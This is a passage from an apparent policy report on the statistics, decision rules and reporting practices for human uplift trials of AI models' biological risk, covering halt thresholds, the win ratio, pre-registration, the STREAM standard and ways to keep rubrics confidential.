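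Suppose someone believes before the trial that there is a 20% chance the model raises the completion rate from 2% to 10%, and an 80% chance it has no effect. If the AI arm then has at least one completion, the probability that the model has this effect rises only to 24%. If the AI arm has at least three more completions than the control arm, the probability rises to about 76%.

How high the probability of danger should be before a developer acts depends on how disruptive the action is. A developer might add safeguards at 24% but want a probability closer to 76% before halting training for months. If it considered a missed danger nine times as bad as a needless halt, it should halt whenever the probability is above 10%. If the probability were 20% before the trial, the developer should halt before running it, and the result could only give it grounds to resume. The probability would fall to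 about 3% if the completion rule did not trigger, which is low enough to resume, but only to about 15% if the average rule did not trigger.

Developers can therefore respond differently to different results of the same trial. A single success could lead to an expert review of that participant's work and a larger trial, while a clear difference in completion rates between groups could lead to a halt. The Frontier Model Forum notes that several companies use tiers, so that some safeguards take effect well before a risk becomes intolerable.

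Combining several evaluations can also reduce errors. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a developer raises a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. If each condition has a 10% false-alarm rate and a 60% chance of detecting a dangerous model, and their errors are independent, the combined rule has a false-alarm rate of about 1% and a detection rate of 68%. Raising the level when any one condition holds would detect 99% of dangerous models but give false alarms 41% of the time. In practice, the errors would be linked, since evaluations often share weaknesses. A three-of-five rule could also leave the risk level unchanged despite the most direct evidence of danger, such as a laboratory trial in which many more people succeeded with AI than without it.

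### The win ratio

Organisers can rank completion, critical failures and scores by importance instead of choosing one. Medical researchers do this in trials where outcomes differ greatly in importance, such as death and a hospital stay. They compare every patient in one group with every patient in the other on the most important outcome, and move to the next outcome only if the pair is tied.

In an uplift trial, the first comparison would be completion. If both people completed the task or both failed, the person with fewer critical failures would win. If they tied on that too, the higher fractional score would decide. The win ratio is

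number of pairs the AI participant wins ÷ number of pairs the control participant wins.

| Pair | AI participant | Control participant | Decided by | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completed, score 0.70 | Failed, 1 critical failure, score 0.90 | Completion | AI |
| 2 | Failed, 2 critical failures, score 0.55 | Failed, 5 critical failures, score 0.65 | Critical failures | AI |
| 3 | Failed, 3 critical failures, score 0.50 | Failed, 3 critical failures, score 0.60 | Fractional score | Control |

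The AI participants win two pairs and lose one, so the win ratio is 2, even though the control participant has the higher fractional score in every pair. A trial with 75 people per arm would have 5,625 pairs.

This method needs no weights and gives one result to test, which avoids choosing among several outcomes afterwards. It also works when nobody completes the task. In Anthropic's virology protocol trial, every participant had at least two critical failures, so critical failures would have decided most pairs.

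However, the win ratio remains insensitive to rare completions even when completion is compared first. If 10% of the AI arm and 2% of the control arm complete the task, completion decides only about 12% of pairs, with the AI participant winning 9.8% of all pairs on completion and losing 1.8%. If the remaining pairs split evenly, the AI arm wins 54% of all pairs and loses 46%, so a five-fold rise in completion produces a win ratio of only 1.17. With 75 people per arm and a 7% false-alarm rate, a test based on the win ratio would detect this difference about a quarter of the time, even less often than a comparison of means would.

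The result can also favor the wrong arm. In the earlier constructed trial, the AI arm had the only two completions. If critical failures were equal among those who failed, that arm would still win just 10% of pairs, for a win ratio of 0.11.

In a win ratio, a win by one hundredth of a point counts as much as a win by completion, so the ratio does not show how many extra people succeeded. Organisers can partly solve this by publishing the number of wins and losses at each level. The win ratio is most useful as a secondary outcome for tasks that almost nobody completes, but it is a poor basis for a halt rule meant to be triggered by rare successes.

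### What to fix in advance

Before the trial starts, the organisers need to record the primary outcome, the list of critical steps, every cut-off, the number of people in each arm and the action that each result would trigger. This avoids later arguments about what "significant" meant. For example, a developer could register that it will delay release if at least three more people in the AI arm than in the control arm meet the laboratory success criterion within eight weeks. It would also register that each arm has 75 people and that dropouts count as failures.

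STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, covers much of this. It has 28 criteria, each worth one point if a report satisfies it fully and half a point if it does so partly. Developers must state which scores would be evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and when they chose those scores. They must also state what results would have changed their conclusion and, for full credit on that criterion, whether they registered this interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. They may change the interpretation later if they disclose the change.

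STREAM is a standard for automated tests of models and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift trials, so some of its advice needs adapting. It recommends reporting both the mean and the maximum score, because a single dangerous answer from a model could matter a great deal. An uplift trial also needs to report the maximum score from a control arm of the same size for comparison.

Even its invented example of a good rule doesn't specify the outcome. One of the five conditions is a "Novice uplift effect of at least 30 percentage points", which could refer to completion or to rubric scores. In Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4, the average score rose by 38 points, but every plan had critical failures. The trial would have met the condition if it applied to scores, but not if it applied to the share of successful plans.

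After the trial, the most useful thing organisers can publish is a table with one row per participant, showing their arm, whether they completed the task, their number of critical failures and their fractional score. Readers could then calculate the mean, the share of participants with zero critical failures, the win ratio or the result at a different cut-off. Organisers should still state the share with zero critical failures for each arm.

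When one plan can trigger the halt rule, readers also need to know whether a single generous grader could have triggered it. STREAM requires developers to describe how graders settled disagreements and how often they agreed. For the catastrophic-scenario trial, Anthropic reports only that there were "multiple external expert graders".

A working group that began in 2026 may produce a common reporting format. The non-profit NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* describes meetings that NTI and Concordia AI convened for evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group's planned template has fields for the procedure, results, uncertainty and intended use in decisions. The group also stresses that how to interpret an uplift study depends on whether it has enough statistical power to detect an effect large enough to matter in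 practice.

NTI also plans an exercise in which participants apply the same finding to decisions about safeguards, deployment and release. It is meant to show whether they disagree about the evidence, the likely attackers or the decision rule. For instance, two people who accept the same Active Site counts might still disagree because one would halt after any success, and more data would not resolve that. The group is voluntary and will not make release decisions, so its template will matter only if developers adopt it.

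### Rubrics and hazardous information

Publishing a list of the critical steps for making a virus could help attackers by showing them what they have to get right. It could also spoil the test if a future model learns the rubric from its training data. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, lists safety-critical datasets and test sets at risk of such contamination among the information evaluators may need to withhold.

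This is a strong objection to publishing full rubrics, but most of what readers need to check a decision rule contains no biology. Organisers can safely publish the number of items and critical steps, the weights, the cut-offs and the table of participants' results. They can also publish one sample item with the sensitive parts removed, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend for automated tests.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from it in their report. In an uplift trial, the reviewers could confirm that the organisers fixed the list of critical steps before the trial, that each step is critical, and that graders applied the same list to both arms. The reviewers should also say what they did not check. A general statement that the methods were sound would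 be much less useful.

Organisers can also prove that they did not change a secret rubric. Before the trial, they publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. Any change to the file would change the code, and nobody can feasibly work out a long document from its code alone. When reviewers receive the rubric, they recalculate the code and check that it matches the published one. A match shows only that the rubric is unchanged, so reviewers still have to judge its quality.

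A government institute or a security-cleared contractor could do this review, but the NTI working group cannot, because its members may discuss only public information. Reviewers whom the developer chooses and pays may be reluctant to criticise it. Panjabi wants independent evaluators to test models before deployment so that the public does not have to rely on voluntary company disclosures. If such evaluators ran the trial, they would hold the rubric from the start, and the developer would see only the results.
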